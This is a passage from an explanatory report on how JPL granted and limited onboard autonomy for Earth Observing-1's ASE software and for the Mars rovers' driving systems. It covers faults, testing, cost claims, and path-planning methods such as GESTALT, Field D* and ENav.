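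The June case is good evidence for having several layers of checks, because SCL repaired damage that CASPER had done. The January case shows that checks can also cause problems. The rule about the transmitter didn't protect the satellite from any specific hazard, and it caused the loss of a contact. JPL concluded that removing the rule posed no risk, but this was a judgement about one rule, and the team had to make such judgements repeatedly as ASE met situations that the models had not covered.

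Some of the cuts the team had made to ASE before putting it into service also caused problems. In December 2004, a mission planner gave two consecutive pictures the same file number, and the recorder could not store the second one. A module of the planning software could have represented the rule against duplicate numbers, but the team had left that module out to save space. They added a check to a program on the ground instead.

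### Testing only what had changed

JPL had planned to test each version of ASE with a large set of simulations. The simulations were very useful for the early versions. For later ones, Chien and colleagues found that they took months of work and revealed little, and the team didn't have the resources to continue them. The team then designed tests around whatever was new in a release. When they added instrument calibrations to the model, for example, they tested the parts of the model that dealt with calibration.

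The crash in early 2005 shows the weakness of this approach. The new routine damaged CASPER, which engineers had no particular reason to examine when testing the routine. But repeating the full set of simulations might not have helped, because the testbeds could not supply the routine with valid data. A better testbed would have been more useful than more tests. ASE's developers had already spent several hundred thousand dollars on three testbeds, the last of which took a year to become fully functional, but these were far less capable than those of a typical large NASA mission, such as the Mars rovers.

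When a flight revealed a mistake, the team had three options:

- **Work around it.** Operators could almost always avoid the problem by changing how they used the satellite. This limited what the satellite could do, gave them more work, and sometimes made it more likely that they would make a mistake themselves.
- **Patch the software in orbit.** This was quicker than a new release, but the patch could introduce errors of its own.
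- **Wait for the next release.** Besides the three weeks of uploading, a major release required days of checks during which the satellite did not work normally. The team uploaded only four versions in about 18 months.

The models were much easier to change than the code. The team could upload a new model as a file and restart ASE, whereas a code patch altered the program stored on the satellite. People who knew the satellite but not the software could also read the models more easily. This helped because so many of the faults came from mistaken assumptions about the satellite, and the team had put those assumptions in the models.

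### Less monitoring and more cautious developers

At first the team followed every detail of what ASE did. Later they watched it about as closely as they would a conventionally operated satellite, and by 2005 they were moving toward "lights out" operation, with little or no routine human attention. This took more engineering than they expected. They had to work out the smallest set of measurements that would show what ASE was doing, and then automate sending, processing and displaying them.

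With less supervision, operators sometimes noticed a fault only when something they expected failed to arrive, as happened with the 11 lost pictures. In May 2005, CASPER stopped working after a new ground program deleted a file it was reading, and ASE missed two contacts before the operators stepped in. Such delays were acceptable because the satellite's original software still protected it and the usual loss was a few pictures.

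From September 2004 the satellite also carried Livingstone 2, a newer version of the diagnosis program in Remote Agent. It could detect faults but not respond to them. Tran and colleagues explain that it monitored only the satellite, so it would not have detected a fault in CASPER or SCL.

The operators came to trust ASE more than some of its developers did. Chien and colleagues report that some developers became very risk-averse, and that the operators were often more willing to test and use the software aggressively. The researchers link this to the long time the two groups spent together. JPL's developers made long visits to Goddard and watched the satellite's daily operation, while the operators learned how ASE worked.

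There may also be simpler reasons. The developers had traced the faults and knew how easily the testbeds could mislead them. They also had more to lose from a serious accident. ASE spared the operators tedious work, and they had seen the satellite recover from its failures. Their confidence was reasonable, but most of what they had seen was ordinary operation, which provides little evidence about rare faults.

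### What ASE saved

The satellite's operating costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and JPL credits ASE with about $1 million of the $2 million reduction.

Other estimates differ. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million a year, and credits the whole saving to ASE and the automation of the ground system that came with it. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) gives a more careful estimate. The operators put the cost of planning about 100 observations a week at $0.92 million with ASE and $1.94 million without it. Most of the saving came from needing fewer people to plan the mission and write command sequences. Fewer operators also had to work at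 weekends, because ASE's goals were uploaded automatically.

This last estimate is the most convincing, because it compares the cost of the same amount of work with and without ASE. The operators then stayed within the new budget for the four months from October 2005, which supports the lower figure. The higher figure, for the work without ASE, is still an estimate, although the operators based it on past spending where they could. None of these savings estimates subtracts the cost of developing ASE.

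NASA Earth Observatory's *NASA's On-orbit Test Bed* reports a much larger drop, from about $7,500 per picture to less than $600, and attributes it to ASE's scheduling and the automatic requests from other satellites. But the cost per picture also falls when a satellite takes more pictures. Earth Observing-1 was originally planned to take several a day, and by 2005 it was taking about 16. Chien and colleagues credit much of this increase to the operators, and say that most of the easy improvements had come before ASE.

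### A hundred times more science?

JPL also claims that ASE increased the satellite's scientific return more than 100 times. The figure comes from comparing how much data the satellite recorded with how much ASE sent down:

| Subject | Data recorded (MB) | Data sent down (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 |
| Ice | 38,100 | 304 | 125 |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 107 |
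| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 |

Sherwood and colleagues describe the gain as the number of scientific events captured per megabyte sent down. Suppose the satellite takes 100 pictures of equal size and one shows an eruption. Scientists learn about one eruption whether the satellite sends all 100 pictures or only that one, but sending only that one makes the return per megabyte 100 times higher. So the figure measures how much transmission ASE could save, and does not mean scientists made 100 times as many discoveries.

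Such a reduction in data is valuable when the radio link limits a mission, as it often does for a spacecraft far from Earth. It would also let a satellite look for events more often than it could send pictures. But the ratio does not show how many events ASE missed, or how useful the discarded data might have been for other research.

JPL then estimated the gain in dollars. It valued the satellite's pictures at $2.4 million a year and conservatively assumed that ASE had made them ten times as valuable, which added $21.6 million a year. Over five years this added $108 million, out of total claimed savings of $113 million. Nobody was paying ten times as much for the pictures, so NASA could expect to save only the remaining $5 million, which came from lower operating costs.

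It is easier to show that ASE helped by making scheduling faster. Before ASE, people usually chose targets one or two weeks ahead. With ASE, they commonly made changes two days ahead, and by 2010 the satellite could accept a request five hours before it passed over the target. When equipment failures shut down two ground stations that normally handled over half of the satellite's contacts, the planning software produced new schedules within hours.

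### Routine operation until 2017

After its full adoption, ASE still had interruptions at first, and its longest continuous run by April 2005 was three weeks. It managed the satellite's routine activities until 2017 and issued about 3 million commands, according to JPL's 2019 review, *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*.

Much of the automation was on the ground, where a program called ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, built the schedule. CASPER then adjusted it on the satellite. The table below, based mainly on a comparison by Sherwood and colleagues, shows how the work changed.

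| Task | Before ASE | With ASE |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the requested targets | People | People |
| Selecting targets from the ranking | People | ASPEN, on the ground |
| Scheduling downlinks and turns | People | ASPEN, on the ground |
| Working out the detailed plan | People | CASPER, on the satellite |
| Choosing a new target after analysing a picture | People | ASE's classifiers, on the satellite |
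| Changing the plan to fit the new target | People | CASPER, on the satellite |
| Planning changes to the orbit | People | People |

Stuart Frye, who led the satellite's operations, told NASA Earth Observatory in 2010 that "targeting is 100 percent automated." Ordering a picture had once taken an engineer 67 steps, but by then the engineer sent a single goal. If two goals conflicted, the scheduling software chose between them based on their subject and the cloud forecast. People still requested many of the pictures and decided which subjects mattered most.

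Some requests came from a sensor web, a network linking the satellite to other satellites and to instruments on the ground. For example, if another satellite detected heat at one of about 100 volcanoes, the network could request a picture from Earth Observing-1 without anyone's approval. ASE then fitted the request into its plan if it could. Scientists set the conditions for triggering a request at each volcano. They might require several high-confidence reports for Kilauea in Hawaii, which is often active, but only one low-confidence report for a volcano that seldom erupts.

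More than 35 per cent of the pictures that the volcano network requested showed heat from an eruption. JPL says this is over 100 times the rate for an instrument that observes continuously, but that instrument covers everywhere, including places with no volcano. It would be fairer to compare the network's rate with the rate for pictures of volcanoes chosen by experts, but JPL does not make that comparison.

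ASE also came to rely less on scientists' handwritten rules. The team trained a classifier on images that scientists had labelled to tell snow, water, ice and land apart, and it outperformed the handwritten version. In later experiments, ASE mapped minerals in Nevada and detected buildings in rural Thailand because they looked different from their surroundings. The mineral mapping remained a demonstration because the satellite's processor was slow.

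The final totals on JPL's project page show that ASE seldom used its most ambitious ability, which was to change its plans after detecting an event in its own pictures. Of 67,104 pictures, 5,971 came from the sensor web. ASE analysed pictures on board for signs of an event in 1,470 cases and found them in 257. That is one detection that could change its plans for every 261 pictures the satellite took. Volcanic eruptions and floods are rare, so the low number does not mean ASE failed. But ASE mostly scheduled and carried out requests, so its long record offers much less evidence about how well it chose its own targets.

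The satellite ran low on fuel in 2011. Operators then stopped maintaining its orbit and kept a small reserve for avoiding debris, according to Spaceflight101's *NASA's EO-1 Earth Observation Mission Ends after setting Technological & Scientific Standards*. NASA switched it off on 30 March 2017, for reasons unrelated to ASE. It had worked for more than 16 years, although it was meant to last only one (Patel, 2017, *A Farewell to EO-1*).

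Teams on other missions were interested mainly in ASE's ability to analyse pictures. JPL adapted it to find clouds and dust devils (small whirlwinds) in pictures taken by Spirit and Opportunity, and scheduled the upload for May 2006. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the pictures the rovers took to look for clouds contained any, so sorting them on Mars could greatly reduce the amount of data sent to Earth. JPL was also preparing software for Mars Odyssey, an orbiter whose heat-sensing camera was almost always on but could keep only about 5 per cent of its data. Neither the rovers nor Odyssey had a computer powerful enough to run CASPER, so people on Earth would still have to plan what the spacecraft did next.

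## Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity: autonomous driving chosen one drive at a time

Once JPL had adopted ASE, the software ran Earth Observing-1 week after week. The people who drove NASA's Mars rovers, by contrast, granted autonomy one drive at a time. Before each drive, they decided whether the rover could choose its own path, often for only part of the way.

Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. NASA meant each to work for 90 sols and drive at least 600 metres. It had some experience with autonomous driving from Sojourner, a much smaller rover that landed in 1997 and was the first spacecraft with onboard software for it. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports that Sojourner's operators greatly underused this software, partly out of general caution.

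### Three abilities that planners could combine

The new rovers had three driving abilities, which rover planners could switch on or off independently. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues, in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe them as follows:

- **Terrain assessment.** The rover photographs the ground ahead and looks for obstacles.
- **Path selection.** The rover chooses its own moves toward a goal instead of following a list of moves from Earth.
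- **Visual odometry.** The rover measures how far it has really moved by tracking features between images. Otherwise it estimates its position by counting wheel turns, which gives the wrong answer when the wheels slip.

In directed driving, the rover follows a path chosen on Earth. In guarded driving, it follows such a path but checks the ground and stops if the next stretch looks unsafe. With AutoNav, the rover assesses the terrain and selects a path itself, so it can steer around an obstacle and keep going. The table shows how far each rover had driven in each mode by 15 August 2005.

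| Mode | Checks the ground ahead | Chooses its path | Measures its real motion | Spirit | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | No | No | No | 451 m | 1,973 m |
| Directed, with visual odometry | No | No | Yes | 410 m | 561 m |
| Blind, to a waypoint | No | Yes | No | 2,196 m | 1,911 m |
| To a waypoint, with visual odometry | No | Yes | Yes | 379 m | 121 m |
| Guarded | Yes | No | No | 36 m | 117 m |
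| Guarded, with visual odometry | Yes | No | Yes | 0 m | 0 m |
| AutoNav | Yes | Yes | No | 1,315 m | 1,262 m |
| AutoNav, with visual odometry | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 m | 0 m |

The rovers drove about a quarter of their combined distance using AutoNav and about 60 per cent blind, without checking the ground or measuring slip. These distances are the rovers' own estimates, which are too high wherever the wheels slipped unnoticed.

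A rover could choose its path without having much authority. When Spirit drove blind to a waypoint, it corrected its heading if a rock had turned it off course, but it did not check the ground ahead for hazards, so people had to make sure beforehand that the ground was safe.

### Why planners chose each mode

Speed mattered most on flat ground. Directed driving covered roughly 120 metres an hour, while AutoNav reached only 36 on clear ground and 10 among obstacles. Visual odometry also limited the rovers to 10 metres an hour, and using it with AutoNav reduced this to 6. The rovers' 20 MHz processor caused most of the delay, often taking two or three minutes to process one pair of images.

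Biesiadecki and colleagues compare several ways to cover 70 metres. Driving the first 50 metres blind and the last 20 with AutoNav takes about an hour and a half. Using AutoNav all the way takes two to seven hours, depending on the terrain, and adding visual odometry may raise that to 12. Energy and temperature usually allowed only one and a half to two hours of driving per sol, so the mixed drive was the only one likely to fit.

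Planners therefore had the rover drive blind for as far as they could see that the ground was safe, then let AutoNav continue until time ran out. On the firm plains where Spirit landed, they could plan blind drives of up to 70 metres. Farther away, they could not make out every dangerous rock, and a slight rise could hide several metres of ground. Opportunity's plains had almost no rocks, so its planners could plan longer blind drives. Over sols 383 to 385, Opportunity drove 106 metres blind and then 284 metres autonomously.

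Blind driving took more planning on Earth. In the first months, planners needed up to ten hours to prepare a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later they often needed only two to four hours for more than 100 metres. AutoNav would have saved some of this work, because planners would not have had to find every obstacle themselves. But the rover's driving time was usually scarcer than the planners' time.

On slopes, the main problem was slip. In the Columbia Hills, Spirit's wheels often slipped by up to 50 per cent. The rover could safely drive blind there for only three to ten metres before it risked sliding into something. With visual odometry it could go farther, driving for an hour or two at ten metres an hour. In *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Maimone, Cheng and Matthies credit visual odometry with making driving safer on steep and sandy ground and reducing the days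 needed to reach interesting places.

AutoNav was too slow to run alongside visual odometry on most slopes, so a climbing rover could track its position but not detect new obstacles. Planners marked the obstacles by hand, which made preparation much longer, since one sol's drive could need several hundred commands.

Planners often switched between modes within a drive. On sol 436, Spirit drove 1.5 metres in directed mode and half a metre in guarded mode. It then climbed for 19 metres with visual odometry, past rocks that planners had marked, while its wheels slipped by 0 to 87 per cent. Finally, it drove 10.5 metres with AutoNav into an area nobody on Earth had seen, behind a ridge, and stopped when its allotted time ran out.

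Sometimes AutoNav was the only way to go farther. On sol 109, planners sent Spirit down from the rim of a crater and over the local horizon, 50 metres away. They had no pictures of the ground beyond, so they could not choose a path there. Later pictures showed that Spirit had steered around large rocks on slopes of up to 9 degrees.

Guarded driving had a more specialised use in the last move after an AutoNav drive. To use a rover's arm, engineers needed a picture of the ground that would end up under it, taken by the rover shortly before that move. Planners could not know in advance where the move would begin or whether the way would be clear, so they specified the direction and let the rover check the ground first. On sol 147, this check stopped Spirit from driving into a rock.

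### The limits on each drive

The rovers had an envelope in every mode, including directed driving. Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006), in *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software*, divide the checks into three layers. Command limits restrict when and for how long the rover may drive. Reactive checks stop it when a measurement goes out of range. Predictive checks, which need terrain assessment, look for danger ahead. The main limits outside terrain assessment were these:

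| Limit | What stops the rover |
|---|---|
| Time | A command takes too long, or a set time of day arrives |
| Tilt | The rover leans too far forward, sideways or overall |
| Suspension | The wheel supports bend too far, for example because a wheel has dropped into a hole |
| Motor current | A motor draws too much current, for example because a wheel has jammed |
| Progress | The rover has not moved a set distance after a certain number of steps |
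| Keep-out zone | The rover gets too close to an area that planners have marked on its map |
| Sunlight | The solar panels tilt too far away from the Sun |
| Conflicts | The arm is not stowed, or the rover is communicating with Earth or an orbiter |

The rover checked most of the reactive limits eight times a second. Planners could change these limits to suit the terrain. A rover could lean 45 degrees without tipping over, for instance, but driving on slopes above 25 degrees required special approval from mission controllers. The steepest slope either rover drove on in this period was 31 degrees.

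Opportunity's planners also set suspension limits according to how well they could see the ground. Holes and small craters were the rover's main hazards after it left Endurance Crater. For the first 30 to 60 metres of a drive, where pictures would have shown any serious hole, the planners set loose limits. The rover then continued blind with stricter limits, and finished with AutoNav. If a wheel dropped into a hole and tripped the suspension limit, the rover's commands could tell it to back up several metres and continue with AutoNav, because AutoNav could detect holes. In this case a fault gave the rover more authority, because the planners' knowledge of the ground had turned out to be wrong.

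Keep-out zones were only as reliable as the rover's estimate of its position. On a slippery slope, a rover that estimated its position by counting wheel turns could slide into a forbidden area while its map still showed it outside. This is one reason planners combined keep-out zones with visual odometry.

### How GESTALT chose a path

The terrain software was called GESTALT, short for Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain. In AutoNav it worked as follows:

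1. The rover takes two pictures from cameras mounted side by side. By matching points between them, it calculates the positions of thousands of points on the ground. Spirit obtained about 15,000 from each pair.
2. It sorts these points into a grid of 20-centimetre squares. Spirit's grid measured 10 metres by 10.
3. Around each square, it takes a round patch 2.6 metres across, which is large enough to contain the rover whichever way it faces. It fits a flat plane to the points in this patch.
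4. It gives the patch three scores. The slope score depends on how steeply the plane tilts, the roughness score on how far the points stray from the plane, and the step score on the greatest difference in height within the patch. The square at the centre keeps the lowest of the three.
5. It lays possible paths over the grid, normally 96 of them, and combines the scores of the squares each one touches. Most paths are arcs, and some begin with a turn on the spot.
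6. It adjusts each total to favour paths that lead toward the goal and need little change in steering.
7. It follows the best path for a short distance, usually 50 centimetres, and then chooses again. If no path is good enough, it photographs the ground in the opposite direction. If it still finds nothing, it stops.

GESTALT's scores ran from 0, for impassable ground, to 255, for perfect ground. Typical limits were a slope of 20 degrees, a roughness of 7 centimetres and a step of 20 centimetres. Suppose a patch slopes by 5 degrees, its points stray from the plane by 1.4 centimetres, and its greatest step is 12 centimetres. The slope is a quarter of its limit, so it scores three quarters of 255, or 191. The roughness is a fifth of its limit and scores 204. The step is 60 per cent of its limit and scores 102. The square gets the lowest of the three scores, 102.

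Suppose this patch lies straight ahead and the goal is slightly to the right. This simplified example uses three arcs, averages the values of the squares along each one, and leaves out the preference for steady steering. The averages and the goal factors are invented.

| Arc | Average score | Goal factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 210 | 0.7 | 147 |
| Straight ahead | 102 | 0.9 | 92 |
| Right | 180 | 1.0 | 180 |

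The rover turns right, although the ground on the left is a little safer. If a path is safe enough, progress can outweigh a small difference in safety. Because the rover soon takes new pictures and chooses again, it can change course before it has gone far.

The method was very cautious. It treated the rover as a solid disc, so one tall rock made all the ground around it impassable, even if the wheels could have passed on either side. Maimone and colleagues say that people could very often drive a rover safely through places the software had ruled out. The first version compared heights across the whole 2.6-metre patch, and several times it treated a rise the size of a baseball pitcher's mound as an obstacle. In April 2004, JPL sent both rovers new software that could recognise such mounds as safe. It also let a rover skip taking new pictures when the old ones already showed that every path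 was clear.

The software also had to work on ground that its tests had not covered. Engineers had tested it almost entirely with cameras fixed low on the rover's body. The soil at Opportunity's landing site was too fine for these cameras to pick out enough points to match, so engineers switched to its mast cameras. These showed more detail but a narrower strip of ground, so Opportunity could still detect an obstacle but had less information about how to get around it.

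A more serious weakness was that GESTALT assessed only the shape of the ground, so it could not detect loose sand. People could often spot it in pictures, but not always. On a 16-degree slope near Larry's Lookout, Spirit's wheels slipped completely and it made no progress. A few metres farther on, they slipped by only 20 per cent on a 19-degree slope, yet planners could see no difference between the two surfaces.

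### Stuck in a sand ripple, 2005

By April 2005, Opportunity had crossed many sand ripples without trouble, and planners were used to sending it long distances blind. On sol 446, during one of these drives, its wheels dug into a ripple and kept turning. Maimone reports that the rover moved only 2 metres in 50 metres of blind driving. More than half of each wheel was buried, and getting the rover out took five weeks.

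People had chosen Opportunity's route that sol, and AutoNav was not steering. AutoNav probably wouldn't have prevented the accident, because GESTALT could detect only geometric hazards, and Biesiadecki and colleagues do not consider the ripple one. The progress check could not have helped without visual odometry, because the rover would have counted every turn of its wheels as progress.

Visual odometry could have revealed the slip, and Spirit's planners were already using it for this purpose. On sol 339, a potato-sized rock had jammed in one of Spirit's wheels, and removing it took a week. When Spirit reached similar ground more than 100 sols later, planners told it to measure slip and stop if it bogged down. On sol 454 it detected about 90 per cent slip and stopped, with rocks about to fall into a wheel. It was ready to drive again after a day. Opportunity got stuck less than two weeks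 later. But Spirit had been on a steep slope, while Opportunity was on a plain where none of the ripples had yet been dangerous.

Opportunity's long run of easy drives, like ASE's routine operation, was poor evidence about rare dangers. Planners could have limited the damage by occasionally measuring slip, even though nobody could have predicted which ripple was dangerous.

On sol 603, a slip check measured 44 per cent slip and stopped Opportunity after about 5 metres of blind driving. The rover lost one day. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues say in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that JPL has relied on visual odometry since sol 446 as its main protection against rovers getting stuck.

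Spirit's planners first set the rover to stop at 40 per cent slip, but this interrupted too many drives, so they raised the limit so that the rover would stop only when slip was nearly complete. A lower limit protects the wheels better but loses sols when it stops a drive that could have continued safely.

The accident led planners to give the rover more authority to stop a drive, but not to choose a route. Letting it stop was much easier to accept, because an unnecessary stop usually wasted a day, while a bad route might mean losing the rover.

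### Field D*: planning beyond the next few metres

GESTALT could also get trapped in a dead end. On sol 108, the day before its successful drive over the horizon, Spirit spent 105 minutes and 47 steps trying to get past a cluster of rocks. The direct route was unsafe, but the software's bias toward the goal kept the rover from going far enough around them.

In 2005, JPL began adding Field D*, a route planner from Carnegie Mellon University. Field D* scores every square on a map, with higher scores for more difficult ground, and finds the route to the goal with the lowest total. That route can be a long detour that first leads away from the goal. When the rover detects new obstacles, Field D* updates the map and the route. The rover could still drive the next stretch only if GESTALT rated it safe.

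Hayati, Rankin and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Robotics Technology Infusion to the NASA Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Project*, describe how JPL added Field D* and three other new abilities to the rovers' software. Engineers developed these abilities and tested them one by one from April 2005 to January 2006. They then spent three months checking that the additions had not damaged the existing software, and in May 2006 they ran realistic rover operations on Earth. They left some known bugs unfixed because time was short and operators could work around them. The rovers on Mars started using the new version in September 2006.

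Having Field D* on board did not mean that it could steer. JPL planned five tests on Mars:

1. AutoNav drives as before, while Field D* plans its own route in shadow mode and sends the results to Earth.
2. Field D* helps steer on ground without hazards.
3. Field D* helps steer among hazards.
4. The rover makes a drive of more than 25 metres with it.
5. The rover uses a map sent up from Earth.

Hayati and colleagues had successfully completed three of the tests by the time of their paper. The third took place on sol 1160, nearly eight months after the new software started running. Planners marked a small crater and some tall rocks as keep-out zones, and Opportunity steered around them. It also avoided unmarked rocks 10 to 15 centimetres high.

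Much of the delay came from practical constraints and had little to do with doubts about the software. One of Spirit's wheels no longer turned, so only Opportunity could do the driving tests. Opportunity was exploring the rim of Victoria Crater, so planners tested only when it was heading away from the rim, to rule out any chance of it driving in. They also had to find suitable ground for each test and a time when it would interfere little with the science.

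JPL introduced the other abilities in a similar way. For example, before JPL let the rover steer using a new program that visually tracked a target, the program had to follow a small rock through eight images without affecting the drive. AutoPlace, which could position the rover's arm without waiting for people to approve each movement, moved the arm in only three of its first six attempts. In two of the others, the rover's pictures did not show enough of the ground, and in the third, someone entered a wrong setting. AutoPlace treated any space it could not see as occupied, so when information was missing, the arm stayed still rather than risk a collision.

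JPL decided separately for each ability whether a test on one rover also counted for the other. A success with Field D* on Opportunity would clear it for Spirit too, but AutoPlace had to pass on both because the settings for the two rovers' arms differed slightly.

### Curiosity inherits the software

Curiosity landed in August 2012 with newer versions of GESTALT, visual odometry and Field D*. Planners could again choose between directed, guarded and autonomous driving. They could also tell the rover to avoid only the zones they had marked, without looking for other obstacles. Curiosity's processor ran at 133 MHz, more than six times the speed of the older rovers' processors.

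Curiosity had little need for AutoNav at first because it had landed close to places that interested the scientists, and for the first 200 sols it mostly followed directed paths. Planners did not begin using AutoNav to extend drives beyond the ground they could see until after the first year, when the team wanted to drive as far and fast as possible. On sol 385, Curiosity drove 141.5 metres, 5 more than planners had predicted, because AutoNav went around some hazardous ground near the end. Its longest drive in its first seven years was 142.5 metres, on sol 665, and it used AutoNav for the last 25 metres.

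In this period Curiosity also had some authority over how often it checked for slip. Planners could have it measure slip at every step, usually a metre long, or only once every 20 metres, a distance they chose based on how deep they were willing to let the wheels sink if the rover got stuck. In a third mode, the rover switched from occasional to constant measurement if its tilt, motor current, turning or slip suggested trouble.

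### Wheel damage and a return to caution

About 14 months after Curiosity landed, the team noticed an alarming number of cracks in the rover's aluminium wheels (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*). By August 2021, four of the treads that stiffen the wheels had also broken.

GESTALT checked for slopes and obstacles that could endanger the rover but did not score wheel wear, so ground that passed its tests could still be bad for the wheels. Steering on harsh ground also did more damage than driving straight, and a rover that picks its own way around obstacles may have to steer more. Planners could choose different ground, but AutoNav would have needed new software to do the same.

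In the meantime they made AutoNav more cautious. On sol 677, Curiosity did not cross a ridge because GESTALT marked a place impassable if heights differed by 20 centimetres anywhere in a patch 2.6 metres across. JPL had relaxed essentially the same rule on Spirit and Opportunity ten years earlier because it blocked harmless mounds. Curiosity turned sharply away from the ridge, but was too close to it to continue and stopped 36.8 metres short of its goal. The lost distance was at least partly deliberate, because the team had accepted stricter limits to protect the wheels.

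Planners also sometimes chose guarded driving over AutoNav because a route the rover found for itself might wear the wheels. They would drive the rover up to a small area they could not see, and it would continue along their chosen route only if it judged that route safe. Otherwise it would stop rather than choose a detour.

Sand led to a second cutback. On sol 672, Curiosity partly sank into the ground while driving backward. It was in an automatic mode that let it decide how often to measure slip, and this mode stopped the drive early. Around sol 710, the rover made poor progress through rippled sand in Hidden Valley. After these two events and the wheel damage, planners generally preferred to have it measure slip at every step because this gave the fastest reaction, even though the automatic mode had stopped the rover at the first sign of serious trouble or soon after.

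### Why so little of the driving was autonomous

Curiosity was newer than Spirit and Opportunity, with a faster processor and well-tested software, but it used AutoNav less. AutoNav accounted for about a quarter of the distance Spirit and Opportunity had driven by August 2005. In 2025, Ono and colleagues put the autonomous share of Curiosity's distance at only about 6 per cent. The counts may not use exactly the same rules, but the gap is too wide for differing definitions to explain.

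Use of visual odometry moved in the opposite direction. Rankin and colleagues report that Curiosity used it for over 88 per cent of its driving in the first seven years, which they call a choice to benefit from onboard autonomy. The 6 per cent figure evidently excludes visual odometry. The two figures describe different kinds of authority, since Curiosity could nearly always detect that it was slipping and stop, but it seldom chose its route.

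Slow computing explains part of this. At its top wheel speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, Curiosity takes about 24 seconds to drive a metre. Taking and processing the pictures for visual odometry takes another 47 seconds on average, so a rover that checks for slip every metre stands still for about two thirds of the time. Once planners wanted constant slip checks, adding AutoNav meant even longer stops, because it needs more pictures and more calculation. AutoNav also uses the same mast cameras as visual odometry, usually pointed in different directions, and the rover can turn them only while it is stopped.

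JPL later worked on letting Curiosity process pictures while it drives. *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving*, by Maimone, Patel and colleagues, describes a three-year test campaign for the new software. Testing took that long even though the software was supposed to save time on something the rover had already done thousands of times. This helps explain why teams often changed how they used their existing software instead of replacing it.

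Curiosity's work also gave it few chances to benefit from AutoNav. Its drives averaged 28.9 metres in the first seven years. They were often short because scientists wanted to reach a nearby rock or examine the ground with the arm. AutoNav is most useful beyond the area that people can see in pictures, and many drives ended before leaving that area.

There is little sign that planners avoided AutoNav because it had failed. Curiosity attempted 738 drives in those seven years and completed 622. Of the 116 that stopped early or never started, only seven ended because the software could find no safe path, and five of those were guarded drives. One more ended at the ridge on sol 677. In all eight cases, the software stopped the rover as intended. The most common expected reason for ending early was running out of time, which was often the plan for AutoNav drives.

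AutoNav therefore lost authority despite its good safety record. The record showed that GESTALT could keep a rover away from large rocks and steep slopes, but not whether it would choose ground that spared the wheels, which became the planners' concern after the wheels began to crack. Even the evidence about rocks is limited, because planners usually placed AutoNav's waypoints to avoid the most dangerous areas and so were partly responsible for the safe drives.

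Granting authority one drive at a time made that authority easy to cut back. Planners could pick another mode the next morning without proving that AutoNav was faulty or persuading a review board to withdraw an approval. But it also made autonomy easy to leave unused, because nobody had to justify choosing a directed drive, and when planners rarely use a method, they get little new evidence about how well it works.

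Curiosity's software did gain authority over the speed of each wheel. From sol 1678, the rover mostly drove with a program that adjusts those speeds eight times a second. Previously the wheels had turned at constant speeds, even when one was climbing a rock and had farther to go than the others. The program estimates the shape of the ground from the rover's tilt and suspension, and speeds up or slows down each wheel to match. It made some drives slower, which planners accepted to preserve the wheels. They still chose most of the routes themselves.

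## Perseverance: self-driving as the normal way to travel

Curiosity's planners seldom used AutoNav, partly because the rover had to stand still while it worked out where to go. Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, can do these calculations while moving, so using AutoNav takes little time away from driving. In the spring of 2022 it drove 5 kilometres in a month, 95 per cent of that distance with AutoNav.

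### A second computer for images

Perseverance has two processors of the type that runs Curiosity. One is the main computer. The other processes images with the help of a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, 2023). With AutoNav on, Curiosity pauses for about two minutes at each step, whereas Perseverance usually pauses only to turn its wheels to a new angle. Both rovers have a top speed of about 150 metres an hour. Perseverance is the first NASA rover whose wheels, rather than its cameras or computer, limit how fast it can drive autonomously.

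By December 2025, Perseverance had averaged 93 metres an hour when it steered around obstacles itself and 82 when it followed a path sent from Earth, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *Roving on the Edge*. Planners tend to use directed driving for short first stretches and difficult ground, so these figures don't prove that AutoNav is faster on the same terrain. But AutoNav is no longer much slower, and Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) write in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that the team often chooses it for this reason.

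JPL wrote a new path planner for Perseverance, ENav (Enhanced Navigation), because faster computing alone would not have been enough in Jezero Crater. GESTALT, the terrain software on the earlier rovers, often failed to find a path where rocks covered 10 per cent of the ground. Rocks cover up to 15 to 20 per cent of the ground in Jezero, according to *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018).

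### How ENav chooses a path

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020) describe the version of ENav from shortly before the landing in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*. It repeats the following cycle about once a metre:

1. **Height map.** Like GESTALT, ENav sorts points measured from a pair of pictures into a grid. It gives each square the average height of the points in it.
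2. **Cost map.** On a coarser grid that covers a larger area, ENav scores each square by its slope, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. Squares that are too steep or inside a keep-out zone get an infinite cost. Ground the rover has not yet seen costs more than ground it knows to be flat.
3. **Candidate paths.** The rover cannot steer while it is moving, so every path consists of arcs with a fixed curve. ENav combines 14 possible turns on the spot (including no turn) with 11 possible arcs of 3 metres, followed by another 11. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead.
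4. **Ranking.** ENav adds up the time each path takes, the cost of the squares it crosses, and the estimated cost of getting from its end to the goal. It then sorts the paths from cheapest to most expensive.
5. **Clearance check.** Starting with the cheapest path, a program called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation) checks whether the rover can drive it safely. After finding a safe path, ENav checks some of the others until it reaches a set limit, and then selects the cheapest path that has passed.
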